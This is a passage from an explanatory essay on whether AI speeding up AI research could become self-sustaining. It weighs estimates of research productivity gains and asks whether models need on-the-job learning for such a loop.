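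### Does the speed-up feed itself?

A company can double its pace of research without starting an intelligence explosion. If AI made researchers ten times as productive and then stopped improving, progress would speed up at first, then gradually slow as the easy discoveries ran out. Good's argument requires each improvement in the models to speed up research enough that the next one comes sooner.

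Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation, estimates how much help researchers must be getting. Capability comes from better software and more computing power. If only software progress has sped up, it must be perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Software progress needs both labour and experiments. If those two count equally, researchers must be getting through work at roughly the square of that speedup, or four to nine times as fast once the uncertainty in the first step is included. Keeping up the pace for months also means finding harder and harder improvements, so Cotra arrives at about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

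Cotra's calculation uses an elasticity of 1 between labour and computing power. At 0.5, with equal shares, more labour could at most double the speed of software progress, so a factor of 2.5 would be impossible. If METR and Cotra are roughly right, computing power doesn't yet limit progress as much as the more pessimistic models imply.

Part of the gain may be a one-off, though. If the share of OpenAI's research chips running coding models grew 100-fold, it must have started at 1% or less, and it can't grow 100-fold again. Other companies that have moved chips from experiments to AI labour will face the same limit.

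Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether the loop already sustains itself, meaning that progress would keep accelerating even if the company stopped adding people and chips. They estimate that for this to happen, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make research at least 15% more productive. One point is roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Claude gained 16 points between early 2025 and Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's engineers reported that it made them about four times as productive. That is about 9% per point, below the 15% needed. The engineers probably exaggerated, so the true figure may be lower.

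This estimate is from September and averages over a period that began when coding tools were nearly useless for research. If reported productivity has since risen from four times to twelve, and the models improved by no more than about seven points in between, the latest gains would pass the 15% mark. This is only a rough indication, because it relies on two informal self-reports and treats an engineer's productivity as if it were the productivity of research as a whole. But it suggests that the loop could pass the 15% mark without anyone noticing for a while.

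Cotra says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, and Mowshowitz thinks AI could be fully automating its own development by then. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis as well. The data so far cover only one doubling of speed, measured with a wide margin of error. A naive extrapolation assumes that more doublings will follow, which is possible and has some support from the estimates of r.

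### Did the models need to be fast learners?

As far as anyone outside Anthropic knows, the models behind this speed-up had fixed weights while people used them. They kept notes and worked with long inputs, and developers trained better models every few months, but none of them learned on the job in Patel's sense.

The prospect of AI speeding up AI research seems to count against the view that learning is the missing ability. AI research takes place on computers, success is often easy to measure, and AI companies have better data on their own work than on anyone else's. Developers can therefore train a model for it in advance, much as Sutskever's first student practised for 10,000 hours for programming contests. If such training is enough to double the pace of AI research, the second student's ability to learn quickly may not be necessary. AI could then transform AI research before it can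 replace a bookkeeper, and people who define AGI by performance would have predicted this better than those who define it by learning.

The evidence can also be read more favorably to the learning view. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, which are the easiest for developers to train for. Cunningham and colleagues think AI researchers may be good at improving test scores but less good at "major breakthroughs that enable models to learn efficiently in new environments". The loop of AI improving AI would then produce models that keep getting better at the tasks they are trained for, but not much better at learning new ones. There are signs of this gap in research itself. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced people solve in hours or days, and finding an unfamiliar bug requires learning from each failed attempt.

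On this reading, most of the lasting learning happens in the company rather than in the model. People and AI systems work out what went wrong with one generation, and the next training run puts the lessons into new weights. A large training run can take three months or more, so there are at most about four rounds a year. Developers can make smaller improvements to an existing model between runs, but a model that kept learning as it worked wouldn't have to wait for those or for the next run. It would also learn more from each experiment, and so need fewer chips to make the same discovery. Fast learning would help most with training time and the supply of chips, the two points where the loop is most likely to stall.

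The results on unfamiliar games are evidence against a purely narrow speed-up. Between March and September 2026, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 99.9%, and by October leading models had begun to benefit from repeated attempts at Epoch AI's board game. The speed-up in those months therefore included some ability to learn new things within a session. It is still unknown whether this will extend to lasting learning in messier jobs.

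Fast learners might also be a result of AI-driven research rather than its starting point. Cunningham and colleagues mention that an AI system trying only to raise test scores could happen to discover a very sample-efficient algorithm that updates a model's weights during use. DiscoRL is a small precedent. Kokotajlo expects AI to learn on the job sooner than Patel does because AI could do much of the research. In that case, Patel would be right that broad deployment has to wait for better learners, but the wait could be short.
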